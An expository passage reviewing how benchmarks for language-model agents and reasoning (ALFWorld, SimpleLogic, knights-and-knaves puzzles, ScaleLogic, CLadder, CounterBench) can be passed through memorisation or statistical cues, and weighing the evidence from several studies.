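Agent-FLAN lost an average of 29 points across the four changes and AgentGym lost 24, while AgentRefine gained slightly. If the 134 tasks are the unseen set, as seems likely from their number, only 75 of them involve heating, cooling or cleaning. Agent-FLAN solved 61 fewer tasks after the first change, so it must have failed most of those 75. It had memorised the wording of the commands, and testing it in new rooms could not have revealed this because every room used the same wording. *AgentRM* (2025) reports average drops of 25.6 and 30.3 points for the same two agents, but these figures are so close to those of Fu and colleagues that they may not be independent.

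In SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, Agent-FLAN tried to visit drawers and countertops that exist only in ALFWorld. It solved 1.1% of the SciWorld tasks, compared with 7.8% for Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.

### Grades of unseen

Splits can be graded by how much they change. The table assumes that the model has had no other exposure to the test material.

| New at test | Example | What success rules out | What could still explain it |
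|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The training episodes that Gandhi and colleagues kept for validation | Memorised items | Any regularity of the generator |
| Layout | ALFWorld's seen set | Memorised sequences of actions | Knowledge of the particular room |
| Room | ALFWorld's unseen set | Memorised rooms | Fixed commands and a routine for each task type |
| Task type | The Baby Intuitions test tasks | A separate routine for each training task | A simple rule that works for old and new tasks |
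| Environment | Training in ALFWorld, testing in an online shop | Dependence on one environment's commands and rules | Skills the model had before training, or a similar format |

ALFWorld has no standard split by task type, although one would be easy to make by training on five types and testing on the sixth. Human-written goals are a partial substitute for such a split, since they contain 66 verbs and 189 nouns that the goal templates lack. With these goals, BUTLER's success in the visual simulator falls from 19% to 8% in seen rooms and from 10% to 3% in unseen ones.

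A higher grade of test is not always better at detecting shortcuts. Swapping two objects changes the environment less than building a new kitchen does, but it exposes a rule based on location, which tests in any number of new kitchens could miss. The higher grades are more useful for detecting shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

Researchers also have to avoid using test results to make decisions about the model. Fu and colleagues trained their model for ten passes through the data and reported the version with the best average results. The description suggests that these were test results. If so, this choice favours versions that happened to do well on the test tasks.

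### Training in one environment and testing in another

The top grade is for tests of whether training in one environment helps in a different one. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in the game Minecraft) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the 7-billion-parameter model.

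| Trained in | Same environment | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Skills carried over well within an environment. A model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks improved from 17% to 78% on the harder ones. Training in one environment raised scores in the others by about three points on average. Some gains were larger, such as the 18 points that training on SearchQA added to the WebShop score, apparently because both require good search queries. ALFWorld benefited least. Training in other environments lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld score by about one point on average.

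The one negative average may have arisen because BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on this list. In WebShop, which has no such list, the model's score fell from 29% to 10%.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning in one environment raised a model's score there and lowered it in the other three they used. They first fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on example runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, to give it a reasonable start in those environments and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in one of the four. Training in ALFWorld cut its SciWorld score from 18% to 10%, although both involve finding and handling objects in rooms. Training in Sokoban, which looks nothing like SciWorld, cut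 that score only to 13%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training transfers better from environments that require long plans and present the agent with a lot of information. ALFWorld's descriptions were the shortest of the four, and it ranked last as a training environment. They acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish this pattern, so they also tested part of it directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in half of the training runs. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, in the three environments the model did not train in.

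| Trained in | Before training | After | After, with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

The added details almost eliminated the loss from WebShop training but recovered only about a sixth of the loss from ALFWorld training. Richer descriptions can therefore help, but a lack of detail does not explain most of ALFWorld's poor transfer.

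The two studies used different models and different sets of environments. Liu and colleagues started from a model that had already been trained in three of their four environments, so its scores could fall further. Both studies found that training in one environment had an effect on the others that was either negative or small compared with the gain in the training environment. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* found a similar contrast in a single agent. Its best ALFWorld-trained model solved 76.3% of ALFWorld tasks in unseen rooms and 10.8% of WebShop tasks.

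Xi and colleagues got strong results in all five environments by training one model on all of them. That may be the practical solution for a developer who knows where an agent will work, but it means none of the five can be used to test transfer.

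## SimpleLogic: why randomly generated problems still carry cues

Splitting problems into seen and unseen sets cannot expose a cue that both sets share. Designers can often remove such a cue once they notice it, but some cues follow from the subject itself and appear in any fair random sample. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using logic problems so simple that little else could explain the result.

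### The problems and the two samplers

A SimpleLogic problem consists of facts about Alice, some if-then rules and a query:

```
Facts: Alice kind. Alice tidy.
Rules: If kind and tidy, then calm. If calm, then lucky.
       If brave, then proud.
Query: Alice is lucky?
```

The two facts prove that Alice is calm, and being calm proves that she is lucky. The answer is therefore "true", and the proof is two steps deep. If the query were whether she is proud, the answer would be "false", because nothing proves that she is brave. Each problem has 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and needs at most six steps. The meanings of the adjectives do not affect the answer, and the wording never varies.

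BERT, the early language model that failed on HANS, is large enough to solve these problems. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that its layers applied the rules one step at a time, and this version solved every problem up to depth 10. They then tested whether BERT could learn to do the same from examples.

Drawing evenly from all possible problems would have made a poor training set, since over 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. The researchers used two other methods:

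- Rule-Priority picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules at random, fills them in at random, and then works out whether the query is provable.
- Label-Priority first decides at random which adjectives apply to Alice, and then draws facts and rules that agree with this.

Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem. The researchers generated 560,000 problems with each method, spread evenly over depths 0 to 6. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent on new problems. The last row is for a modified Label-Priority sampler that tends to allow more alternative proofs.

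| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Modified Label-Priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

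The rules of logic are the same whichever program generated the problem, so Zhang and colleagues inferred that BERT had not learned to reason and was relying on statistical features of its training problems. The fourth row is the best evidence for this, because a model that could reliably apply even one rule should score above 67% at depth 1, and a model that was reasoning should not become more accurate again as the proofs get longer.

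The second row is weaker evidence against BERT. The model was nearly perfect up to depth 2 and still scored 96% at depth 3, so it may have learned a procedure that works for short proofs and guessed on long ones. That would be more than a set of cues, though still not the correct procedure.

A pattern in the Label-Priority program might explain part of the failure. The program arranges the adjectives in layers and gives each one above the bottom layer a rule whose conditions all have the same truth value as its conclusion. A model could therefore evaluate those rules by checking only one condition. This shortcut would fail on Rule-Priority problems, where a rule can easily have one true condition and one false one. However, the Label-Priority program also adds random rules that dilute the pattern, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether BERT had learned it.

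### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

The cue they did test is the number of rules. Suppose each rule independently has a 10% chance of proving the query. With n rules, the query is provable with probability

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 19% for 2 rules and 65% for 10. On an even mix of the two sizes, someone who answers "false" when there are 2 rules and "true" when there are 10 is right 81% of the time on the first kind and 65% on the second, or 73% overall. Always answering "false" would score 58%. The guesser does much better than that without reading a single rule.

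Real rules depend on one another, so the numbers will differ, but the trend will be the same. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have the answer "true" more often, unless the designer deliberately prevents it. In the Rule-Priority data, the query was provable in 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80.

The number of facts works the same way. A less obvious cue is what Zhang and colleagues call the branching factor:

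(facts + total length of all rules) / (facts + rules).

The length of a rule is the number of its conditions plus one for its conclusion. The example about Alice has two facts and three rules with a total length of 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, so its branching factor is (2 + 7)/(2 + 3) = 1.8. A higher value means the rules have more conditions to satisfy, and the query is less likely to be provable. Features can also combine, so nobody can list them all. Their exact relationship to the answer differs between samplers, which explains how a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

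### Removing one cue, and then three

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the rule-count cue from the Rule-Priority data. They wanted half the queries to be provable at each number of rules, while keeping the dataset's size and its distribution of rule counts the same. Discarding surplus problems would have left 6,822 problems with 38 rules but only 339 with 80, so they generated ten times as many problems as they needed, about 5.6 million, and selected from those. This took 20 hours on a 40-core processor and balanced the answers for problems with up to 80 rules, which made up 90% of the data.

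BERT trained on the balanced data did better on Label-Priority problems, scoring 68.1% instead of 57.3% at depth 6. The original BERT's accuracy at that depth fell from 95.5% to 88.3% when it was tested on balanced problems. Zhang and colleagues say that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop. That is a little too strong, because balancing also increases the share of unprovable queries with many rules, and those may be harder. Still, the drop and the improvement on Label-Priority problems are together good evidence that the cue mattered. It was clearly not the only problem, since 68.1% is still poor for a model that could in principle get everything right.

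Removing several cues together is much more expensive. If a share p of the problems with a certain feature are provable, and p is above one half, a balanced set can keep only 2(1 − p) of them. The generator therefore has to produce

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems as the designer needs. Among Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are provable and k is about 5.5. If the branching factor must also be between 2.65 and 2.75, the share rises to 97.5% and k to 20. If there must also be exactly 58 rules, the share is 99.1% and k is 55.6. These are minimum costs, because other combinations may be even more lopsided.

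Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing such features jointly is infeasible. This is reasonable for large training sets and long lists of features, but a test set is much smaller. At the last of these rates, 1,000 balanced problems would take only about 56,000 draws. Instead of selecting from random problems, a designer could also take a provable problem and change one detail so that the query is no longer provable, which leaves nearly every count unchanged.

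### Larger models and harder problems

The argument about the data applies to any model because it follows from the logic of the problems, but a given model may or may not learn to use the cues. BERT has to answer after one pass through its layers, while current models can write out a proof. A model with a correct proof doesn't need the number of rules to find the answer.

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) tested larger models on random 3-SAT problems. The task is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C". Nearly every random problem has a solution when there are few conditions per variable, and hardly any does when there are many. The number of conditions per variable is therefore a strong cue, except near the point where problems switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable, at a little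 over four. All the models did much worse on the harder problems, where statistical shortcuts were unavailable. However, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, showed signs of having learned the underlying reasoning.

The drop alone does not show that the models had been using shortcuts. Problems near the switching point also need the most searching, so an imperfect solver that used no shortcuts would do worse there too. The difference between R1 and the other models is more informative than the drop they shared.

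### Knights and knaves

Another way to test for memorisation is to change a training problem slightly. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, did this with puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Oliver claims that he is a knight and that Jacob is a knave. Jacob claims that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight.

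If Jacob is telling the truth, he and Oliver are both knights. If he is lying, he is a knave and Oliver is a knight. Oliver is a knight either way, so his claim that Jacob is a knave is true. If one word of that claim changes so that Oliver calls Jacob a knight, then Jacob is a knight. A model that has memorised the first puzzle will get the second one wrong.

The generator can replace a whole statement or just one part of it, and it makes sure that the new puzzle has a single, different solution. It can also leave the logic alone and change the names, the order of the statements or the words for the two roles. The memorisation score is

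accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles and 40 of those survive the change, its score is 0.90 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.50.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles with a fixed number of islanders. Training accuracy was close to 100% on the easier puzzles. On puzzles with eight islanders, the memorisation score was around 50%. Changes to the logic hurt performance more than changes to the wording, except when knights became liars and knaves became truth-tellers. In that case, accuracy was almost zero and Llama's memorisation score was about 80%. They suggest that the models were biased towards seeing knights as honest, which is a different failing from remembering particular puzzles.

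The score needs a baseline, because a model can score above zero just by being inconsistent. A model that has memorised nothing and has an independent 70% chance of solving each puzzle would score 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Better evidence of memorisation is that scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, especially for harder puzzles.

The models also got better at new puzzles. Training on puzzles of one size usually helped with other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked steps, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none, and about 90% of new four- and five-person puzzles. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason while they memorised, but add that the models may have learned shortcut rules that solve only some puzzles.

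These puzzles have a cue much like the number of rules. A statement that joins two random claims with "and" is true about a quarter of the time, while one that joins them with "or" is true about three quarters of the time. Islanders who say "and" therefore tend to be knaves and those who say "or" tend to be knights, although requiring a single solution may shift these odds. But a guesser who is right about each islander 75% of the time would get all eight right in only 10% of puzzles, so GPT-4o mini must have learned something considerably better than this cue.

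Another experiment by Xie and colleagues is less convincing. Llama improved even when every training answer was wrong, and they suggest that it learned from the roles that were still correct. They flipped a random number of roles in each puzzle, from one to all of them. If every number was equally likely, more than half the roles were wrong on average, so these answers seem an unlikely source of reasoning skill. Llama scored near zero before training and may partly have learned how to format its answers. GPT-4o mini, which was already better at the puzzles, did not improve when all the answers were wrong.

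### Imitation and reinforcement learning

These models learned by imitating answers or worked solutions. *Logic-RL* (2025) used the same memorisation score to compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected correct solutions. Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy on new puzzles with little or no increase in memorisation.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) gives a mathematical explanation for a simplified route-finding task. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model how often each next stop appears with the current stop and the destination, but not how to combine two known routes into a third. Zhang and colleagues concluded something similar about BERT. Reinforcement learning captured the connections between stops better than supervised fine-tuning did.

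However, part of the difference may come from the training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes this to the practice of fine-tuning on a single prompt. In Sokoban and a card game called General Points, models could follow altered instructions early in training but soon lost the ability. When the prompt never varies, a model can fit the training data without using the instructions.

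### A generator designed to avoid cues

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ScaleLogic, a generator that builds proofs backwards. It starts with four candidate conclusions, such as "Carol is tazen". For each, it adds a rule that would prove it ("If Carol is wopid, then Carol is tazen"), then something that would prove that rule's condition, and so on to the chosen depth. It leaves one of the four proofs intact and breaks each of the others at a random point by deleting a fact or rule. In versions with negation, it sometimes reverses part of a fact or rule instead. The model has to pick the conclusion that can still be proved.

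All four candidates share one list of facts and rules, so the total number of rules cannot favour any of them. The other controls deal with more ordinary cues:

- The generator draws new names and new five-letter nonsense words for every problem, so no word can become associated with an answer.
- It chooses the broken fact or rule at random, so the break has no fixed position.
- It shuffles the facts and the candidates.
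- It adds up to five irrelevant rules that cannot change the answer.

Wang and colleagues also used Z3, a program for checking logical statements, to verify the answers to 1,000 problems from each version of the generator, and all were correct. This rules out faulty answer keys like ToMi's, but it does not test for cues, and they report no shortcut baseline.

At least one weak cue remains, but it is useful only for very short proofs. If the deleted rule is the last step of a proof, no rule leads to that candidate, and a model can reject it immediately. In the simplest version, a proof of depth D has D rules and one fact, so this happens to each wrong candidate with probability 1/(D + 1). A model that rejects such candidates and guesses among the rest would score 47% at depth 1 but only 28% at depth 8, compared with 25% for pure guessing. These figures ignore the irrelevant rules, which can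 hide the deletion.

To find out what models learn from these problems, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in several ways on the version with the richest logic, at depths up to 8. The table gives percentage accuracy on new ScaleLogic problems, on eight mathematics and science benchmarks (averaged), and on ZebraLogic, the logic-grid puzzles that leaked into Olmo 3's training data.

| Training | ScaleLogic | Eight benchmarks | ZebraLogic |
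|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| Fine-tuning on correct proofs | 97.3 | 24.1 | 4.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, random rewards | 32.2 | 48.1 | 61.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewards for correct answers | 90.3 | 55.7 | 75.1 |

A cue found only in ScaleLogic would not help with competition mathematics, so the last row suggests that the model learned something more general. It may partly have learned to work for longer, since its responses grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600. Random rewards did not help here, although they did in the earlier experiments with Qwen2.5 on MATH, so the gain is less likely to come from recalling leaked answers.

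Wang and colleagues also checked the written reasoning of this last model. Out of 2,000 attempts, 1,768 had the right answer, with an average of about 50 definite statements each. A theorem prover confirmed that 94.6% of these statements followed from the given facts. In 89.4% of the correct attempts, earlier statements also supported the final answer. There was no such evidence behind BERT's success on SimpleLogic. A model that merely exploited a cue could have reached the answer without getting so many intermediate steps right, although written reasoning does not always show how a model reached its answer.

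The model fine-tuned on proofs did even better on this check, with 98.2% of its statements correct, but still failed almost everywhere else. Its ZebraLogic score is far below what guessing would score on a multiple-choice test, so it may have stopped giving usable answers to such questions. Poor results on a different test therefore don't by themselves show that a model has learned a shortcut.

Reinforcement learning did not remove the limit on depth. Models trained on proofs of up to 12 or 14 steps could solve some longer ones, but their accuracy fell to chance at about three times their training depth. Larger models without this training also got worse as the proofs grew. GPT-4o was close to chance by depth 8, while Qwen3.5, the best of the six models tested, was still above chance at depth 32. Small errors add up over a long proof, so this decline would be expected even from models that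 use no cues.

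## CLadder: a causal-question generator whose patterns could be learned

BERT learned SimpleLogic's cues because researchers trained it on SimpleLogic. When a generator is public, a model may pick up such cues without anyone intending it. CLadder, a generator of questions about cause and effect, came out in 2023, and more than 20 other evaluations have since used its data. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) argued in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that recent models' high scores most likely come from patterns learned from CLadder data rather than from causal reasoning. They have good evidence that the patterns exist and are easy to learn, but much weaker evidence that the leading models rely on them.

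### How CLadder writes a question

Each question describes a small world of yes-or-no variables. The program picks one of ten question types, a causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects), a story that gives the variables names, and a set of probabilities. It computes the answer, which is always yes or no, and fills in templates to produce the text. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) rebuilt the graphs in symbolic form and counted ten small families, each with three or four variables.

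*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) includes a CLadder question about a couple and an alarm clock. The husband affects both his wife and the alarm, and the wife affects the alarm. A table shows how likely the alarm is to ring.

| | Wife doesn't set it | Wife sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband doesn't set it | 8% | 54% |
| Husband sets it | 41% | 86% |

The wife sets the alarm 74% of the time if her husband doesn't, and 24% of the time if he does. The question is whether the husband has a positive effect on the alarm if we disregard the effect through his wife. To find this natural direct effect, a solver keeps the wife's behaviour as it would be if her husband did nothing:

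0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) = 0.32.

The answer is yes. A question about the average treatment effect would ask for the husband's total effect, including the part that runs through his wife. For the same household, and in plainer wording than CLadder's, it might read:

```
The husband influences his wife and the alarm clock.
The wife influences the alarm clock too.
When the husband leaves the alarm unset, it rings 42% of
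the time. When he sets it, it rings 52% of the time.
Does his setting it increase the chance that it rings?
```

The average treatment effect is

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)),

where "do" means that someone intervenes to set X, as opposed to just observing it. Nothing in this graph affects the husband's choice, so the observed percentages are also the ones an intervention would produce. The effect is 52 − 42 = 10 points, and the answer is yes.

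Observed percentages can mislead when something affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to severe cases.

| | Mild cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recover without the drug | 80% | 30% |
| Recover with the drug | 90% | 40% |

Half of all patients are severe cases, but they make up 80% of those who get the drug and 20% of those who don't. Overall, 50% of treated patients recover and 70% of untreated ones, so the drug looks harmful although it helps both groups. The severity of the illness is a confounder. The correct method, backdoor adjustment, compares patients of equal severity and weights each group by its share of all patients:

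Σ P(z) · [P(Y = 1 | X = 1, z) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0, z)] = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10.

### Comparing the first two probabilities

Clarke and colleagues found that a much simpler rule correctly answers nearly all of CLadder's average-treatment-effect questions. It compares the first two probabilities in the text and checks whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". In the alarm question, the second number is higher and the word is "increase", so the answer is yes. The rule also works for most questions about the effect of treatment on the treated, which ask how people who received a treatment would have fared without it.

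For the alarm question, however, this rule is just the correct calculation. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, print a similar question from their own generator. Their worked solution first checks for confounders, finds nothing to adjust for, and subtracts one probability from the other. (The printed answer still looks wrong. The question is whether an outcome would become more likely, its probability falls from 44% to 5%, and the answer key says yes.)

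The rule fails in the drug example. If the text lists the percentages in the order of the table, the first two are 80% and 30%, which compare mild with severe cases among untreated patients. Applying the rule would wrongly suggest that the drug lowers the chance of recovery. Some of CLadder's average-treatment-effect questions contain as many as seven probabilities, and comparing the first two is unlikely to be a valid method for those. If it still gives the right answer, that is an artefact of how the questions were generated. Clarke and colleagues don't report the rule's accuracy for these questions separately, although that figure would best show how serious the problem is.

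CLadder's worlds can be used to distinguish the two methods. In the worlds that Xun tested, the correlation between the observed association and the true effect was only −0.17, so anyone who relied on the raw association would often be wrong.

### What a simple classifier and a little training can do

To test how well superficial features could predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its features included the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, which of them was larger, and whether the text contained any of 27 words and phrases, such as "increase" and "overall". It had no access to the causal graph. It trained on part of a set of 9,866 newly generated questions and answered 87% of the rest correctly.

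They also fine-tuned four open language models that had probably not seen CLadder before. The training questions came from the published data and the test questions were new, so this directly tested the effect of exposure to the generator. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 questions, and above 94% after training on 16,000.

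The models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters but improved at about the same rate. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were learning superficial features, which is plausible, especially since the training rewarded only the final answer and included no worked solutions. But a small model can also learn when to subtract one number from another, so similar rates of improvement don't show whether the models learned superficial features.

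### Which questions separate the shortcut from the solution

The results by question type are more informative than the averages. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
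| Collider bias | 100 | 56.9 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Natural direct effect | 81.2 | 80.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

The average-treatment-effect questions are of little use for telling reasoning from shortcuts, because all the models do well on them. Answering them means comparing two percentages, which models can evidently do without having seen CLadder. The four open models scored between 80% and 97% on them before fine-tuning, and GPT-4 from June 2023, which was almost certainly trained before CLadder was public, scored 98.5%.

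Deterministic counterfactuals provide the best evidence that the models can do more than match patterns. These questions give logical rules, such as that a room is dark if someone blows out the candle, instead of probabilities, and ask what would have happened if something had been different. The random forest did no better than guessing, while both GPT models with reasoning answered over 93% correctly. The patterns that Clarke and colleagues identified cannot explain this result, though another classifier might find cues that the forest missed.

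Collider-bias questions have the simplest pattern. They are about two causes of the same effect, which can be correlated among selected cases even though neither influences the other. CLadder's answer is always no when the question is whether one cause affects the other, and always yes when the question is whether it does *not*. The program shows a correlation but doesn't use it to compute the answer. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should answer these questions easily, yet GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70% right with reasoning, and GPT-5.2 only 59%.

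On questions about the effect of treatment on the treated, the random forest beat all the GPT models. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored 88% or 89% with reasoning, about ten points lower than a model using the forest's shortcut would have scored. Their similar scores suggest that their answers differed from the answer key on many of the same questions. Those questions may be ambiguous, or the key may be wrong.

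Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 81% to 95%. Applying a rule that only compares two numbers shouldn't take much reasoning, so part of the gain probably came from working out the answers properly.

Clarke and colleagues list another potential shortcut that seems less of a flaw. In some graphs, two variables both affect a third but not each other, so the effect of one on the other is always zero. A model can get this answer from the graph without using the probabilities, but working out from a graph that one variable cannot affect another is a basic part of causal reasoning.

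### Removing what a solver needs

Clarke and colleagues next ran ablations, testing five frontier models on questions with the background statement, the description of the causal graph, or both removed. Without this information the questions have no unique answer, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

The models therefore hardly needed the stated graph. They may have ignored causal structure altogether, or they may have guessed the graph from the rest of the question. The alarm question gives the wife's behaviour separately for each choice her husband makes, which suggests that he influences her. When a question gives only two percentages, it is natural to assume there is nothing to adjust for, and in CLadder that is often true.

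In the harsher tests, the researchers removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Clarke and colleagues argue that no model should beat chance on these tests without using shortcuts.

That is too strict because deterministic counterfactuals and collider-bias questions, which make up 14% of the test set, don't need probabilities. A model that got all of them right and guessed on the rest would score 57%, so they could account for up to seven points above chance if these averages include them.

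A single remaining number also helps in guessing which of two probabilities is higher. If the two are independent and equally likely to take any value, someone who sees that one is 90% can guess that the other is lower and be right 90% of the time. Guessing "lower" when the visible number is above 50% and "higher" when it is below is right 75% of the time on average, without any knowledge of CLadder.

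In the published easy set, the causes in each everyday story work in consistent directions, so knowing the story is often enough to predict the answer even when all the numbers are removed. A model could use this cue through ordinary common sense, such as knowing that setting an alarm makes it more likely to ring.

Success on an incomplete question doesn't show how a model answers the complete one, as with the partial-input classifiers for language inference. A fairer test would let the model reply that it doesn't have enough information. Chen, Chen and Lu built such a test set by removing two necessary conditions from each question and telling the model how to report that something is missing.

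Xu and colleagues tested the number rule more directly by adding irrelevant sentences with percentages of their own, such as an 85% chance that the husband is awake when his wife sets the alarm. In the example they print, these sentences come before the real data, so a model that only compared the first two numbers would be comparing irrelevant ones. The GPT, Llama and Phi models they tested handled irrelevant information better than a hypothetical change to one of the probabilities, which lowered accuracy by about 20%. The hypothetical change also adds a step to the problem, so that drop is only weak evidence that the models memorised patterns.

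### Deleting single words

Clarke and colleagues also removed one token at a time from questions about overall probabilities, which require a weighted average. They ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2. On one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to about 0%, although the word has no bearing on the calculation. On a nearly identical question about different variables, the model's accuracy started at 8%, and removing any one of several tokens raised it to almost 100%.

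These reversals show that some of GPT-5.2's answers are very unstable. They are weaker evidence of a learned shortcut, because a rule based on the numbers would give the same answer with or without "hard". The experiment also seems to have used the model without reasoning, and it gets 75% of these questions right that way, compared with 99% with reasoning. A model that has to estimate a weighted average without working it out may well change its answer for trivial reasons.

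### CounterBench

If high scores on CLadder reflected causal reasoning, they should carry over to similar questions from another source. Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench, which Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, built from 1,200 counterfactual questions with nonsense names. Half the answers are yes and half are no. One question gives a list of rules such as "Plog causes Skrim", which amount to the following:

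- Splee, Blen and Druk occur if Nuv does.
- Plog occurs if Druk doesn't.
- Skrim occurs if Plog does.
- Zimb occurs if there is Skrim or Druk.
- Yurd occurs if Zimb does, and Wrox occurs if Yurd does.

The model has to decide whether Wrox would still occur if Nuv and Splee did not. The answer is yes, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. Two doctoral students who specialised in causal inference averaged 97.75% on 200 of the questions.

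The commercial models that Clarke and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. These low scores are surprising because the same two models scored 93–94% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which can be solved in the same way. Much older models can also do much better. In CounterBench's original tests, GPT-4o scored 53% with a plain prompt, but 76% when told to work through the causal steps and 89% with a more detailed procedure and solved examples.

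The low scores are therefore unlikely to be due to inability. In the original tests, several models gave the same answer to nearly every question, which scores about 50% on a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers. The newer models may have done the same, perhaps because the prompt asked for a one-word answer or because they took "causes" in a different sense from the one used in the answer key. Clarke and colleagues could check this by counting each model's yes and no answers.

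The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench. It cannot follow a chain of causes, so CounterBench must contain its own cues to the answers. One possible cue comes from the logic of the questions, as the number of rules does in SimpleLogic. In the five templates printed in the CounterBench paper, every cause is positive, and removing the first cause prevents the outcome. A "yes" generally needs a negation or an alternative cause in the rules, such as "Skrim or Druk". The forest's features include the presence of "or", which could help it identify such questions.

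The forest's success on CounterBench is still puzzling if, as Clarke and colleagues imply, they trained it only on CLadder. It performed at chance on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, which are the CLadder questions most like those in CounterBench.

This comparison also counts against Clarke and colleagues' main hypothesis. Fine-tuning on 4,000 CLadder questions raised the four open models from about 50% on CounterBench to between 59% and 72%. If the commercial models had learned the same patterns from CLadder, they should have improved on CounterBench too. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that these models don't seem to use the combination of features that transfers. The models could have learned other patterns that work only on CLadder, but nobody has identified any.

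### Whether the models had seen CLadder

Commercial models have probably been exposed to CLadder, but Clarke and colleagues do not show this for any of them. They point out that many public repositories contain copies of the data and that accuracy has risen steadily with models' release dates. Newer models are also better at most other tasks, so general improvement could explain the trend. Another group found a more specific hint when OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in CLadder's style without being asked to. Completion tests like those that showed Qwen2.5 had memorised problems from MATH could provide firmer evidence.

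GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.7% on the newly generated questions and between 94.1% and 95.2% on four published sets. It therefore gained nothing from remembering particular published questions, although exposure to the generator would help equally with old and new ones. One of the published sets reverses the direction of the effects in the stories, and others use nonsense words or relationships that defy common sense. GPT-5.5 did about equally well on all of them, so it cannot have depended much on what usually happens in each story.

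CLadder had already replaced nouns with nonsense words in 2023 and found almost no change in performance. It also cautioned that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality", though it claimed that some of its prompts brought out sound causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues mostly object to the stronger claims that others later made.

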